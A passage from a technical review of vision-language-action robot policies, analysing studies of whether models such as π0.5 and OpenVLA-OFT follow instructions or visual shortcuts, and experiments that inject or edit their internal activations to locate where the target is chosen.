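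Their benchmark, LIBERO-CF, avoids this problem by giving each familiar scene a different instruction that the robot could carry out. The new target may be an object that was only background during fine-tuning, or one that the fine-tuning data never contained. The researchers counted which object the gripper touched and which task it completed. The averages over four suites, in per cent, were:

| Policy | Touched the named object | Touched the training task's object | Completed the named task | Completed the training task |
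|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7 | 83.6 | 0.4 | 78.6 |
| π0 | 28.8 | 63.0 | 9.6 | 45.0 |
| π0.5 | 30.8 | 65.6 | 13.2 | 60.9 |

Lack of skill explains only part of this. When Fang and colleagues removed the training task's object from the scenes in one suite, the policies touched the object named in the instruction in 64.4 per cent of episodes, up from 39.0 per cent, and their average success rate doubled to 40.0 per cent.

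Their remedy, counterfactual action guidance, mixes a movement predicted with the instruction and one predicted without it:

$$a_{\text{CAG}} = a_{\text{uncond}} + \omega\,(a_{\text{cond}} - a_{\text{uncond}}).$$

This is Huang and colleagues' prompt guidance, except that the trained instruction is replaced with no instruction. Fang and colleagues set $\omega$ to 1.5 for the π models and 3.0 for OpenVLA-OFT. In π0.5, guidance raised contact with the named object from 30.8 to 40.5 per cent when $a_{\text{uncond}}$ was computed by dropping the instruction. Training a separate image-only model to compute $a_{\text{uncond}}$ raised contact to 46.3 per cent, and task success from 13.2 to 21.7 per cent. On a real arm, the version with the separate model raised success by an average of 17.2 percentage points.

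The training-free gain shows that the instruction was already shifting the movement in a useful direction, but not far enough. If the policy had been a pure $p(a \mid v)$, the two predictions would have been identical, leaving no difference to amplify.

### Moved objects and remembered places

In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) altered the objects, positions, instructions, tasks and surroundings in the LIBERO benchmark. OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5 succeed in over 90 per cent of ordinary episodes, but they mostly failed when objects changed places or the task changed. The best result the researchers single out is π0.5's 38 per cent on LIBERO-Goal with changed positions, where the other two policies scored zero. In example runs, an arm told to fetch the salad dressing reached for the bottle's usual place after the researchers had removed it. The arm followed nearly the same path when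 the instruction was "xxx".

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the policies replay memorised movements and make little use of language. Their position test can't establish the part about language, because a policy could go to the old place for either of two reasons. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, separated these by combining two tests and recording where the gripper first closed:

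| What determines the destination | Objects swapped, same instruction | Same scene, another object requested |
|---|---|---|
| The scene's usual task | the old place | the usual task's place |
| A place remembered for the named object | the old place | the new object's training place |
| The named object as seen | the object | the object |

OpenVLA-OFT, SmolVLA and TurboVLA went to the scene's usual target whatever the instruction was. π0, π0-FAST and, in most episodes, π0.5 went to where the newly requested object had been during training. Zhang and colleagues call this second behavior an instruction shortcut. The Bayesian account of the visual shortcut doesn't cover it, because the instruction does change the movement. But in LIBERO-CF, π0.5 mostly went for the scene's usual target, possibly because many of the objects named there had never been targets, so the policy had not learned a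 location for them.

The result also complicates guidance, because amplifying the effect of the whole instruction also amplifies the effect of the remembered place. With Fang and colleagues' method, π0.5 reached a relocated can of alphabet soup in 5 of 50 episodes, down from 21 without it, and most often closed its gripper on the butter that now stood in the soup's old place. On ordinary LIBERO tasks, success fell from 96.7 to 87.7 per cent.

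Success rates can exaggerate how often a policy chooses the wrong target, because a policy can reach the right object and still fail the task. In Zhang and colleagues' rerun of the position test on LIBERO-Goal, π0.5 reached the right object in 75.8 per cent of episodes but completed the task in only 33.2 per cent. SmolVLA reached the right object in 88.8 per cent of LIBERO-Spatial episodes but never completed the task.

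π0.5 does reach for an object that has moved, but only within a limited range. When Zhang and colleagues moved three LIBERO-Goal objects and left their old places empty, π0.5 reached every object that had moved less than 20 centimetres, 55 per cent of those that had moved 20 to 30 centimetres, and 24 per cent of those that had moved farther. This is consistent with Grant and colleagues' study, in which a real arm re-aimed over 10 to 15 centimetres.

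Neither shortcut is a fixed property of a model family. In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned policies on only two LIBERO-Spatial tasks, each filmed from its own camera angle, then paired each instruction with the other task's angle. When the two angles differed most, π0 followed the camera angle in 99 per cent of these episodes and π0.5 in all of them. Both designs followed remembered places in Zhang and colleagues' tests, where they had been fine-tuned on all the LIBERO tasks.

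### When the scene is ambiguous or the data are varied

The results of these tests may mostly reflect the policies' training data. On LIBERO-Goal, where the scene doesn't identify the task, policies trained with language use the instructions. But LIBERO-Goal is an easy test, because it has only ten instructions and the policies saw them all in training.

Adding a few demonstrations of alternative tasks can greatly improve a policy's success on them. Fang and colleagues trained π0.5 on a real arm with 20 demonstrations of each scene's main task and zero, one or two of each alternative task. On four alternative tasks, it succeeded in 3, 8 and 22 of 40 attempts, respectively. Adding guidance raised these counts to 8, 20 and 30. The extra demonstrations also taught the policy the movements, so better use of language may not explain the whole gain.

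*CAST* (Glossop, Chen et al., 2025) adds variety to training data without new recordings. At points in an existing recording, a vision-language model generates an alternative task the robot could have done and a simple command for it, such as "move the corn to the plate". A policy trained on such commands then produces the matching movement. The same image therefore appears in training with several instructions and movements, which raises the mutual information in the table above.

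Glossop and colleagues compared policies trained with and without these additions on six real manipulation tasks, with ten trials each. The additions doubled the success rate when there were distracting objects on the table. Without distractors, the two policies performed similarly, as the theory predicts, because the task could then be inferred from the scene alone. Human judges rated only about 70 per cent of the added labels in the navigation version of the dataset as correct.

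Variety can also help a policy combine skills. Yang, Na and colleagues (*Same Scene, Different Task*, 2026) consider a robot that has put a yellow cube on a yellow plate and a green cube on a green plate, and must now put the yellow cube on the green plate. They train the policy on familiar images paired with new instructions like this one, and take the target movement from a demonstration of the skill needed at that moment. In simulation, this improved the success of π-family and GR00T policies on new combinations.

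Gerigk and colleagues made the shortcut harder to learn without changing the demonstrations. They trained a small classifier to identify the task from the image features, while adjusting those features to make the classifier fail. For π0, success on the crossed pairs rose from 0 to 48 per cent and shortcut behaviour disappeared. For π0.5, the method worked in two of three training runs, and success on the ordinary pairs fell from 66 to 45 per cent.

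### What to do and how to do it

All of these tests measure whether the robot does the task named in the instruction. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?*, call this the "what" level. At the "how" level, an instruction specifies the manner, as in "grasp the carrot by the green end". They collected failed episodes in the SimplerEnv simulator, had a vision-language model write a correction for each, and reran the episode with the correction added to the instruction. For comparison, they used inverted corrections, such as "left" in place of "right".

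Across three general-purpose policies and 390 failures, corrections rescued 12.8 per cent of episodes and inverted corrections rescued 11.8 per cent. Retrying with a new random seed rescued 28.2 per cent. This comparison favours retrying, because the corrected runs kept the seed that had already failed, but that does not easily explain why corrections did barely better than their opposites. LangForce, which was trained to respond to language, also recovered fewer episodes with corrections than with retries.

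Park and colleagues then retrained five kinds of policy on the same demonstrations, adding a sentence to each segment that described how the robot moved. After retraining, a correction shifted the movement further in the requested direction than an inverted correction did in about 84 per cent of episodes, up from about 53 per cent (chance is 50). Task success didn't reliably improve. In a test where the robot was meant to reach a carrot by going around a transparent barrier, every successful run went over the barrier instead. The policies also did no better than chance at grasping the requested end of the carrot. The added sentences mostly described directions of motion and rarely mentioned parts of objects, so the policies learned to follow roughly the kinds of instruction those sentences covered. The experiments used one robot and one simulator.

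The weakness at the how level can't be a fixed limit of the expert, because changing only the labels altered the response in all five kinds of policy. An instruction like "by the green end" also has to pass through the backbone, so the what and how levels don't necessarily correspond to the backbone and the expert.

### Where the default could be stored

The behavioural tests separate the instruction's influence on the robot's output from the scene's default, but no behavioural test can show which module holds that default. Guidance has the same limitation when it compares finished movements.

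A policy can favour the scene over the instruction even without an action expert. Glossop and colleagues' policies write movements as tokens from a single vision-language model, and the version without added labels still handled distractors badly. A trainable backbone is probably not necessary either. SmolVLA normally keeps its backbone frozen, and Gerigk and colleagues fine-tuned it on a task where the background colour indicated which way to move a cube. When the background and instruction conflicted, the policy always followed the background if the expert had started from random weights, but never did if the expert had been pretrained on robot data. The policy with the pretrained expert still completed the instructed task in only 5 per cent of episodes. If the backbone was frozen as usual, the association between background and movement must have formed in the expert or in the small layers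 connecting it to the backbone.

On the camera-angle task, most replacements for SmolVLA's backbone made the shortcut more common, and PaliGemma, the backbone of π0, had the largest effect. A different backbone also changes what the expert can easily learn, so this result doesn't show that the shortcut lies in the backbone. Gerigk and colleagues blocked attention one layer at a time and found that image information shifts the expert's states towards the shortcut in early layers, and that in some models language shifts them back in later layers.

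LangForce is designed so that the action module learns the scene's default. During training, one branch predicts movements from the image alone, and a stop-gradient keeps that branch's error from updating the backbone.

Zhang and colleagues' intervention on π0.5 comes closest to locating the remembered place. They blocked two routes by which the instruction can affect the movement, and counted how often the arm reached a relocated object, leaving out cases where it might have got there by habit:

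| Blocked link | Reaches to the relocated object, of 200 |
|---|---|
| None | 29 |
| Image tokens to the instruction, inside the backbone | 0 |
| Action expert to the instruction | 64 |

The route through the image tokens carries the object's current position, while the expert's direct access to the words steers the arm toward the object's old position. With objects in their usual positions, blocking that direct access left 199 of 200 reaches intact. This agrees with Shi and colleagues' finding that π0.5 hardly needs that access on ordinary LIBERO tasks.

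Zhang and colleagues used this to improve on whole-instruction guidance. At each denoising step, they computed how much each route changed the predicted velocity, then added five times the effect of the image route and subtracted the effect of the direct one. Without retraining, this increased reaches to the correct object on LIBERO-Object with swapped positions from 22.0 to 52.6 per cent, and task success from 16.6 to 40.8 per cent.

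The soup's old location thus influences the arm partly through the link from the word tokens to the expert, but this doesn't show whether the location is stored in the backbone or the expert. The backbone may already have encoded it in the states of the words "alphabet soup", and the expert may simply use it. Or those states may carry only the object's name, and the expert may have learned where the soup usually is. Blocking the link removes the influence in both cases, so it can't distinguish between them.

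## What happens when the internal activity of one task is put into another?

Blocking a link between the backbone and the action expert shows whether the information passing through it matters. Giving one part the internal states from a different task tests more directly which part chooses the target. Grant and colleagues did this in five VLAs, as part of a study with more than 420,000 simulated episodes, and repeated the main test on a physical arm. When they overwrote states in π0.5's action expert with states from another task, the arm's movements were closer to those for the other task than to those for its own in 99.6 per cent of episodes. They conclude that the backbone selects a motor program and the expert binds it to fixed coordinates.

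The 99.6 per cent result is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because overwriting the last two layers of the expert is close to playing back recorded actions. A less prominent experiment, which edits the backbone's states for the instruction, is more informative about where the goal enters the network.

### The injection procedure and the override rate

In activation injection, researchers record a layer's states during one task, A, and write them over the same layer's states at every step of another task, B. The recordings came from successful runs of A, and during injection the policy received B's scene and instruction.

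The main test on π0.5 injects recorded activity into layers 16 and 17 of the action expert, overwriting the states of all 50 movement tokens. The states of the image and instruction tokens are left unchanged. If task B runs longer than the recording, the injection stops and the policy continues without it, which happened in fewer than 5 per cent of episodes.

Task B nearly always failed under injection. To find out what the arm did instead, Grant and colleagues compared its movements with uninjected runs of both tasks, using the cosine, which is 1 for two movements in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones:

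$$\Delta_t = \cos\big(a_t^{\text{inj}}, a_t^{A}\big) - \cos\big(a_t^{\text{inj}}, a_t^{B}\big).$$

A positive value means that the injected movement resembles task A more than task B. The override rate is the share of positive cases after removing ties, which are differences of at most 0.05:

$$\mathrm{OR} = \Pr\big[\Delta_t > 0.05 \;\big|\; |\Delta_t| > 0.05\big].$$

The formula refers to time steps, but the published rates and their error margins treat each episode as one case.

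An override rate near 50 per cent can come from disruption alone, so it does not mean that half the episodes switched tasks. The control with random states, described earlier, gave 45.5 per cent, since a disrupted movement resembles both tasks about equally. In control runs without injection, the rate was between 0 and 5.6 per cent, because the arm was doing task B.

### Results by model

The current paper and Grant and colleagues' earlier conference draft together give these rates, in per cent:

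| Policy | Override rate without ties | Share of ties | Override rate with ties included | Same, measured by the gripper's velocity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 99.6 | 0.3 | 99.6 | – |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.4 | 20.9 | 77.9 | – |
| X-VLA | 99.8 | 60.0 | 39.5 | 52.8 |
| SmolVLA | 52.1 | 0 | 52.1 | – |
| GR00T N1.5 | 57.0 | – | – | 6.7 |

Among the three highest rates, only π0.5's stays the same when ties are included. X-VLA's 99.8 per cent excludes ties, which made up 60 per cent of cases. GR00T's 57.0 per cent is an average over suites that range from 85.6 per cent on LIBERO-Goal to 33.3 per cent on LIBERO-Long. Its rate dropped to 6.7 per cent when the researchers compared gripper velocities instead of commands. By that measure, GR00T mostly kept moving as in task B, though it still failed to complete that task.

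SmolVLA's 52.1 per cent is the average of 78.6 per cent for injection into its action expert and 25.6 per cent for injection into its backbone.

Grant and colleagues attribute SmolVLA's lower overall rate to the alternating attention layers in its expert, but the weaker intervention it received could also explain the gap. In the other models, they replaced a layer's full output. SmolVLA's code bypasses the usual layer wrapper, so they replaced only what the feed-forward part of each layer adds, and the rest of the state passed through unchanged.

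ACT, a small policy without language, served as a control. Injecting states into it left its output bit-for-bit identical, so the result provides no evidence either way.

### Why the π0.5 result resembles a recording

The layers of π0.5's action expert are numbered 0 to 17. Only a final rescaling and one linear layer come between layer 17 and the predicted velocity, so overwriting layer 17's output determines the velocity. The scene and the instruction can then no longer change it, and overwriting layer 16 as well makes no difference.

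The sampling rule for flow matching then determines what the arm does. Suppose the recorded run started from noise $\varepsilon_A$, followed the velocities $v_1, \dots, v_{10}$ in steps of size $\delta$ and arrived at the action $a_A$. The injected run starts from its own noise $\varepsilon_B$ but follows the same velocities, so it arrives at

$$a = \varepsilon_B + \delta\sum_k v_k = a_A + (\varepsilon_B - \varepsilon_A).$$

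The injected run repeats the recorded movement, shifted by a random offset. If the recorded run went from −0.4 to 0.8, an injected run that starts at 0.1 ends at 1.3.

Grant and colleagues give the same formula in their appendix on the physical arm, where they also report checking it in simulation. The output matched the recorded action exactly when they used the recorded noise, but with fresh noise it was off by 2.18 in one draw and 3.73 in another, for an action of size 1.03. They present this as a source of error that similar experiments should control. It also implies, though they do not say so, that in the main experiment π0.5 plays back recorded movements with noise added. Any policy of this design would do the same, including one that normally tracks objects perfectly.

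A playback would also explain why the arm goes to the recorded coordinates. In LIBERO, the commands are small displacements of the gripper, so an arm that starts from the same pose and makes the same displacements ends up in the same place. Grant and colleagues acknowledge that they have not separated absolute coordinates from coordinates relative to the scene, which would require shifting the whole simulated world. Another useful test would be to start the arm from a different position. If it is playing back displacements, it should miss the recorded place by about the distance its starting position was moved.

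Three of their follow-up experiments fit the playback reading as well.

In the first test, the researchers shuffled the recorded time steps before injecting them. The override rate on LIBERO-Goal fell only from 100 to 87 per cent of 54 episodes, so it must largely reflect the average direction of movement rather than an ordered motor program. A stricter measure compares whole paths, allowing for differences in speed. By that measure, unshuffled injection brought the arm's path closer to that of task A in 90.7 per cent of 270 LIBERO-Goal episodes but in only 11 of 24 LIBERO-Long episodes. The researchers attribute the LIBERO-Long result to rollouts that ended early.

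Grant and colleagues also varied the fine-tuning data from 168 to 1,693 demonstrations to test whether fixed coordinates come from too few demonstrations. All 54 injected episodes counted as overrides at every size. A playback would give this result regardless of how the policy had learned. They also predict that more varied training data should lower the override rate. If the playback reading is correct, more varied data won't lower the rate as long as they inject into the last layer.

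The third experiment mixed the recorded state with the live one instead of replacing the live state entirely. With a dose $\alpha$, each of the two layers outputs $(1-\alpha)$ times the live state plus $\alpha$ times the recorded one. The second layer builds on the first layer's output, so the recorded state is mixed in twice. The recorded state's final share is $1-(1-\alpha)^2$, ignoring what the second layer itself adds.

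| Dose | Approximate share of the recorded state | Episodes that resembled task A, of 35 | Task B completed, of 35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0 | 34 |
| 0.25 | 44% | 4 | 19 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 34 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 94% | 35 | 5 |
| 1 | 100% | 35 | 4 |

The movement switched from task B to task A roughly where the recorded state began to outweigh the live one, as one would expect from averaging two movements. It also resembled task A more at half dose (mean cosine 0.71) than at full dose (0.55), probably because the network can still correct some of its starting noise while part of the state is live.

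Grant and colleagues defend their interpretation mainly with the random-state control. Injected states lie unusually far from natural ones. At layer 16, only 0.4 per cent fell within the range that covers 95 per cent of natural states. But random states lie at least as far away and don't produce task A, so distance alone can't explain the overrides. This is a good answer to the objection that any disturbance would have had the same effect, but not to the playback objection, because random states contain no recorded movement to play back.

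### The tests on a physical arm

For the physical tests, Grant and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 on 335 demonstrations of seven tabletop tasks with a UR10e, an industrial arm. The policy then completed 160 of 210 ordinary trials. For one pair of tasks, they injected the internal activity from each task into the other, again at layers 16 and 17.

In one direction, the arm performed the injected task instead of the instructed one in all 26 trials. In the other direction, it did so in 18 of 26 trials. The arm began all 26 of those trials by reaching for the injected target, a soft toy that it sometimes failed to grasp. Without injection, or with random states, the arm never performed the other task, and the random states made it move incoherently.

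These trials reused the recorded noise because the gripper commands had been badly off with fresh noise. Reusing it removes the random offset, so the network's output should equal the recorded commands. The result of 26 out of 26 therefore shows that the recording and the hardware worked, and that the commands depended on the recorded states and not on the instruction. It can't show that the policy adopted another goal.

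The same applies to the 50 trials with displaced objects described earlier, in which the arm always went to the recorded position. It closed its gripper on empty air, or on the wrong block if one was there. When two blocks had changed places, it stacked them smoothly in the wrong colour order. A displacement of about a centimetre was enough to make a grasp fail. A robot that repeats its commands without visual feedback would make the same errors. With the last layer overwritten, the network had no way to use the camera images, so the test could hardly have shown it tracking the object.

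After the recording ended and the live policy was in control, the arm repeated fragments of its trained tasks, again at the positions from training. The paper gives no counts for this. Without any injection, the same policy reached for displaced objects. Perhaps π0.5 falls back on familiar movements in unfamiliar situations.

### Evidence that the playback objection does not cover

This objection does not apply to results from policies that run without injection. On one LIBERO-Long task, π0.5 failed all 25 episodes in one range of random seeds, though it succeeded in 23 of 25 and 20 of 25 in the neighbouring ranges. X-VLA and SmolVLA also failed all 25 episodes in that range, while OpenVLA-OFT completed 23. Grant and colleagues attribute the failures to brittleness around one layout of the objects. If they are right, three policies with quite different architectures share this weakness, so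 it would be weak evidence about the roles of the backbone and the action expert.

Some experiments also injected activity earlier in a network. In OpenVLA-OFT, each pair of tasks had six episodes, with injection at layer 0, 8, 16, 24, the last layer, or all five. On LIBERO-Goal, every episode that wasn't a tie counted as an override, and task B never succeeded. So the policy did not stay on its own task even when the injection was at layer 0, with 31 layers still to run.

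How much this shows depends on which tokens the injection replaced. If it replaced the image and instruction tokens too, it amounted to showing the policy the other task's pictures and words. If it replaced only the movement tokens, later layers could still use the new scene, so the policy's failure to return to task B would be evidence for a stored movement pattern. Neither case shows what a backbone and an action expert each contribute, because OpenVLA-OFT has no separate action expert.

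The objection applies only partly to SmolVLA's result, because the intervention left much of each state intact. The expert's override rate was still 78.6 per cent, which supports the view that its states contain a good deal of information about where to move.

### Comparing the expert with the backbone

Grant and colleagues' view that SmolVLA's backbone selects the task is less certain. If it were right, injecting the states of task A into the backbone should also make the arm do task A. But the override rate was only 25.6 per cent, about a third of the rate for the expert. On MetaWorld, another set of simulated tasks, the rates were 15.8 per cent for the expert and 9.0 per cent for the backbone.

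The backbone may have scored low because the injection experiment used only feed-forward outputs, which may not carry the instruction. In a separate experiment on SmolVLA, replacing only these outputs in early layers restored a missing instruction in none of 50 episodes, while replacing the full states at the instruction tokens restored it in 44 of 50. The gap between 78.6 and 25.6 per cent may therefore reflect where the researchers could intervene more than what each part does.

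In π0.5, the action expert and the backbone seem to fail in different ways. When activity from another task was injected into the expert, the arm reached for the wrong places, but when it was injected into the backbone, the arm stalled until time ran out. Grant and colleagues take this as evidence that the backbone determines what to do and the expert determines how to do it. They also propose using this difference to diagnose failures, since confident movement to the wrong place suggests a fault in the expert, and a failure to commit to any movement suggests one in the backbone.

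The stalling is hard to reconcile with the architecture, though. π0.5's expert receives all its information about the scene, the instruction and the arm through the backbone. If the injection had replaced everything the expert reads with the states from task A, the expert should have computed task A's movements and the arm carried them out. This apparently worked in another of their experiments, in which they gave π0.5 an empty prompt and injected backbone states from a run with the correct instruction. Success on LIBERO-Goal rose from 6 to 80 per cent, so recorded backbone states can guide the arm through a whole task. Stalling after a switch of tasks may therefore come from a partial or mismatched replacement rather than a lost goal.

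The probe results favour the split only slightly. The comparison given earlier, 76.4 per cent for the backbone against 62.6 for the expert, sets the backbone's best layer against the expert's last:

| Goal classification in π0.5 | First layer | Best layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backbone | 56.4% | 76.4% (layer 13) | 68.9% |
| Action expert | 64.0% | 66.4% (layer 9) | 62.6% |

The accuracy gap between the backbone and the expert is 10 points at their best layers and about 6 at their last layers. The backbone's accuracy rises with depth while the expert's hardly changes, which suggests that the backbone processes the goal information and the expert receives the result. But both parts carry information about the goal from their first layers.

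By contrast, probes for the state of the robot and the scene worked better on the action expert than on the backbone. In SmolVLA, a probe on the expert recovered 58 per cent of the information that a comparison model could extract from the true state, while a probe on the backbone recovered 13 per cent. In π0.5, a probe explained 45 per cent of the variation from the expert's states and almost none from the backbone's. But π0.5's expert gets all its information about the state from the backbone, so the backbone must contain that information in some form that the probe missed, and a failed probe is therefore poor evidence that part of a model lacks the information.

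Grant and colleagues also linked feed-forward neurons in π0.5's backbone to words. The share of neurons associated with motion verbs rose from 25.8 per cent in the first layer to 40.3 per cent in the last, and the share associated with the gripper tripled to 18.2 per cent. They describe a gradual shift from representing what the model sees to representing what it should do. This resembles what Häon and colleagues found, and it doesn't fit a neat division in which the backbone handles goals and the action expert handles movement.

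In another experiment, the researchers tried to separate goal from movement inside the expert. They identified the 20 of 1,024 dimensions in layer 17 that best distinguished four tasks, and replaced only those with their values from another task. The policy still completed its own task in every episode for three pairs of tasks and in 67 per cent of episodes for a fourth. They regard this as evidence that the goal and the movement occupy separate dimensions. But replacing 15 dimensions that they had linked to movement had just as little effect. The simplest explanation is that changing 2 per cent of the state is too little to matter.

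### Restoring a goal without an instruction

A better test of the backbone first removes the instruction. In scenes that allow several tasks, Grant and colleagues replaced the instruction with function words of the same token length, and the policy then rarely did the intended task. Next, they edited the backbone's states at the instruction tokens in one layer, while the policy kept processing live images and computed everything after that layer as usual.

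The edits come from three runs with the true instruction and three with the filler. A patch replaces the state at each instruction token with its average under the true instruction. A gap adds the average difference between the two conditions, computed separately for each token. A single direction adds the same vector at every token.

The counts are successes on the chosen task, and the third row gives the edit that worked best in each model:

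| | π0.5 | SmolVLA | X-VLA | GR00T N1.5 | OpenVLA-OFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True instruction | 139 of 150 | 46 of 50 | 86 of 90 | 91 of 100 | 30 of 30 |
| Filler | 12 of 150 | 0 of 50 | 2 of 90 | 3 of 100 | 6 of 30 |
| Filler with edit | 137 of 150 (patch) | 44 of 50 (patch) | 50 of 90 (gap) | 93 of 100 (gap) | 8 of 30 (gap) |
| Filler with random edit of equal size | 6 of 150 | 0 of 150 | 3 of 90 | 10 of 100 | 6 of 30 |
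| Filler with another task's edit | 2 of 150 | 1 of 150 | 0 of 90 | 0 of 100 | 0 of 30 |

The edit restored the task in four of the five models, though X-VLA recovered only a little more than half of its usual success. In π0.5, a single direction at layer 2 was enough to restore the task in 113 of 150 episodes, and it worked on nine of the ten tasks. A single direction never worked in SmolVLA, so the information must differ from token to token. X-VLA's encoder spreads the instruction into the image tokens, so the edit had to cover them too.

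Playback can't explain these successes, because no recorded movement enters the network and the policy has to find and handle the objects in the live scene. In π0.5, edits worked at layers 2 and 5, while an earlier pilot found no effect at layers 9 and 13. By layer 9, the image tokens have probably already taken in the relevant information from the words. This fits with Shi and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues, who found that the instruction affects π0.5's movements mainly through the image tokens.

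Still, the experiment shows where the instruction is represented, but not necessarily where the policy chooses its target. A full patch at an early layer is nearly the same as giving the policy its instruction back, and any policy that follows instructions should respond to that. In GR00T's standard design, for example, the Eagle backbone is frozen, so it holds nothing learned from the demonstrations, yet an edit there restored the task as well as the true instruction did.

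Grant and colleagues acknowledge two limits. They took each edit from runs of the same task in the same scene, so the edit restores something the policy could already do. They also supplied a goal where none was present, and did not test whether an edit can override a competing instruction.

### Empty prompts, and how the claims changed

The study's claims about language have changed a great deal between versions. In an early workshop abstract, based on three models and about 25,000 episodes, Grant and colleagues wrote that vision "completely dominates language" and that policies succeeded at their normal rate with an empty prompt. The conference draft gives two contradictory success rates for π0.5 on LIBERO-Goal with an empty prompt, 0 per cent in one table and 80 per cent in another.

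The current version reports 5.8 per cent on that suite, against 92.6 with the correct instruction. So on LIBERO-Goal, where only the words identify the task, π0.5 depends on them almost entirely. The success rates with an empty prompt, in per cent, are now:

| | LIBERO-Goal | LIBERO-Object | LIBERO-Spatial | LIBERO-Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 5.8 | 31.6 | 55.0 | 56.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 12.0 | 96.0 | 58.0 | – |
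| X-VLA | 10.0 | 60.0 | 48.0 | 28.0 |

Grant and colleagues now conclude that four of the five models rely less on the instruction than on the scene when the scene reveals the task. OpenVLA-OFT fits this conclusion well, since it performs almost as well without an instruction on LIBERO-Object but fails without one on LIBERO-Goal. π0.5 is a poor fit because removing the instruction also greatly reduces its performance on LIBERO-Object. Some of that drop may come from the empty prompt being unusual rather than from the missing information.

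The workshop abstract also judged the injection experiments only by whether the robot completed the task. It reported no completed tasks in more than 528 pairs and concluded that transfer between tasks fails. The later versions instead measure where the arm moved, and on that basis report a 99.6 per cent override rate. Only the current version includes the tests on the physical arm.

Two claims about why π0.5 fails to respond to new instructions need caution. Huang and colleagues traced part of the failure to changes in the model's image encoder. Grant and colleagues reply that the problem must lie later, in the action pathway, because their probes could read the relevant information with over 99 per cent accuracy. But the probe with that accuracy in π0.5 identified the category of the prompt, not whether the network had linked a word to the right object in the picture.

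They also report that changing the object's name had no statistically significant effect on where π0.5's gripper ended up, and infer that the policy needs a name to start the task but doesn't use it to choose where to go. The LIBERO-Goal test covered 180 episodes and ten names, and because a gripper's final position varies for many reasons, a test of that size can miss a real effect. The inference also conflicts with the paper's other results on LIBERO-Goal, where π0.5 completed 139 of 150 episodes with the true instruction and 12 of 150 with filler. All ten tasks there share one scene, so a policy that ignored the names when choosing where to go could not have told most of the tasks apart.

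## Can a new target be set by editing internal features?

Editing internal features can set a new target to a limited extent. Two studies changed which object or place a robot arm went to by editing the backbone of a VLA that has an action expert. Edits inside the action expert have changed how high the arm lifts an object or how often it succeeds, but they haven't given reliable control over its target. No study has yet set a target by editing features and then shown the arm finding it in a place absent from the demonstrations.

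Grant and colleagues restored a missing task by editing π0.5's internal states at the instruction's words. Most of the studies below keep the instruction and try to change how the policy responds to it.

### Chaining two learned tasks

*VLAs are Confined yet Capable of Generalizing to Novel Instructions* (Li, 2025) studied π0 after fine-tuning on LIBERO. The policy had learned to put the cream cheese in the bowl and to put the bowl on top of the cabinet. When told to put the cream cheese on top of the cabinet, which combines the grasp from the first task with the reach from the second, it failed in all ten attempts.

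Li's remedy uses a "text latent" for each learned task, which is the average of the backbone's states at the instruction's tokens, computed at each layer over all time steps of 20 demonstrations. To check that these averages encode the task, Li replaced the instruction with spaces and added the text latent to the states. Success rose from 28 to 94 per cent on LIBERO-Object, from 16 to 82 on LIBERO-Goal and from 23 to 81 on LIBERO-Spatial.

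To chain two tasks with text latents $T_1$ and $T_2$, Li changes the states $h$ at the instruction's tokens as the episode progresses:

$$h' = h + \big[(1-\alpha)T_1 + \alpha T_2\big] - \big[(1-\alpha)T_2 + \alpha T_1\big], \qquad \alpha = i/\lambda .$$

Here $i$ is the time step and $\lambda$ the number of steps that the transition takes, after which $\alpha$ stays at 1. Collecting terms gives a simpler form:

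$$h' = h + (1-2\alpha)(T_1 - T_2).$$

The edit always lies along one direction, and its sign flips halfway. If the states had just three entries, for cream cheese, bowl and cabinet, the first task would have $T_1 = (1, 1, 0)$ and the second $T_2 = (0, 1, 1)$, so their difference would be $(1, 0, -1)$.

| $\alpha$ | $1-2\alpha$ | Added to cream cheese, bowl, cabinet |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | (1, 0, −1) |
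| 0.25 | 0.5 | (0.5, 0, −0.5) |
| 0.5 | 0 | (0, 0, 0) |
| 0.75 | −0.5 | (−0.5, 0, 0.5) |
| 1 | −1 | (−1, 0, 1) |

The edit first strengthens the representation of the cream cheese and suppresses that of the cabinet, then does the reverse. It leaves the bowl unchanged because both tasks share it. Real states don't separate this cleanly, because no single entry represents an object and the word "bowl" appears at different positions in the two sentences.

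With this edit at all hidden layers, π0 put the cream cheese on top of the cabinet in all ten attempts. Across 20 new combinations with ten runs each, the success rate rose from 9 to 83 per cent.

The controls suggest that the edit matters less than it first appears. The new task's instruction stayed in place throughout, and when Li blanked it, the same edit succeeded in only 25 per cent of runs. The edit vanishes at $\alpha = 0.5$, so a policy with a blank instruction has no task at that point. Li also tested the policy without the edit, switching from the first task's instruction to the second's halfway through the transition, and it succeeded in 69 per cent of runs. A well-timed change of instruction therefore gives most of the gain. π0 could execute the two halves in sequence but did not work out the sequence itself. Li also chose the timing, and shortened the transition for one task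 because the wine bottle stood close to the bowl.

Editing one layer at a time worked best early in the backbone. Edits to several early layers each gave more than 20 per cent success, and the rate began to fall after layer 6. Similarly, Grant and colleagues' edits to π0.5 worked only in early layers.

### Object names that stand for places

Four of Li's 20 tasks required the robot to pick up an object that had never appeared in that scene during training. In one of them, orange juice stood in the wine bottle's usual spot, and the bottle stood in the cream cheese's. Li used text latents from a task about the wine bottle and blended the instruction's word embeddings in the same way, so that the policy's text input named the bottle. The arm went to the bottle's usual spot and picked up the orange juice, even though the bottle was within reach. Across the four tasks, this method succeeded in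 85 per cent of runs. The edit set a new target, but that target was a location learned in training rather than the object named in the text input.

Unedited policies behaved the same way. In LIBERO-Object, the object to pick up is always in the centre or the top-right corner. Li ran the whole suite with only two instructions, asking for the cream cheese whenever the target was in the centre and for the alphabet soup whenever it was in the corner. π0 still succeeded in 94 per cent of runs, and three other VLAs in 86 to 99 per cent. When Li moved the targets elsewhere, all four policies failed every time. The gripper went to the old location, picked up whatever was there and dropped it in the basket.

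Zhang and colleagues later found the same link between names and places in π0. In their tests, however, π0.5 reached every object that had moved less than 20 centimetres, which makes it harder to extend to π0.5 Li's conclusion that VLAs have no true understanding of objects.

### Speed, height and the choice of object

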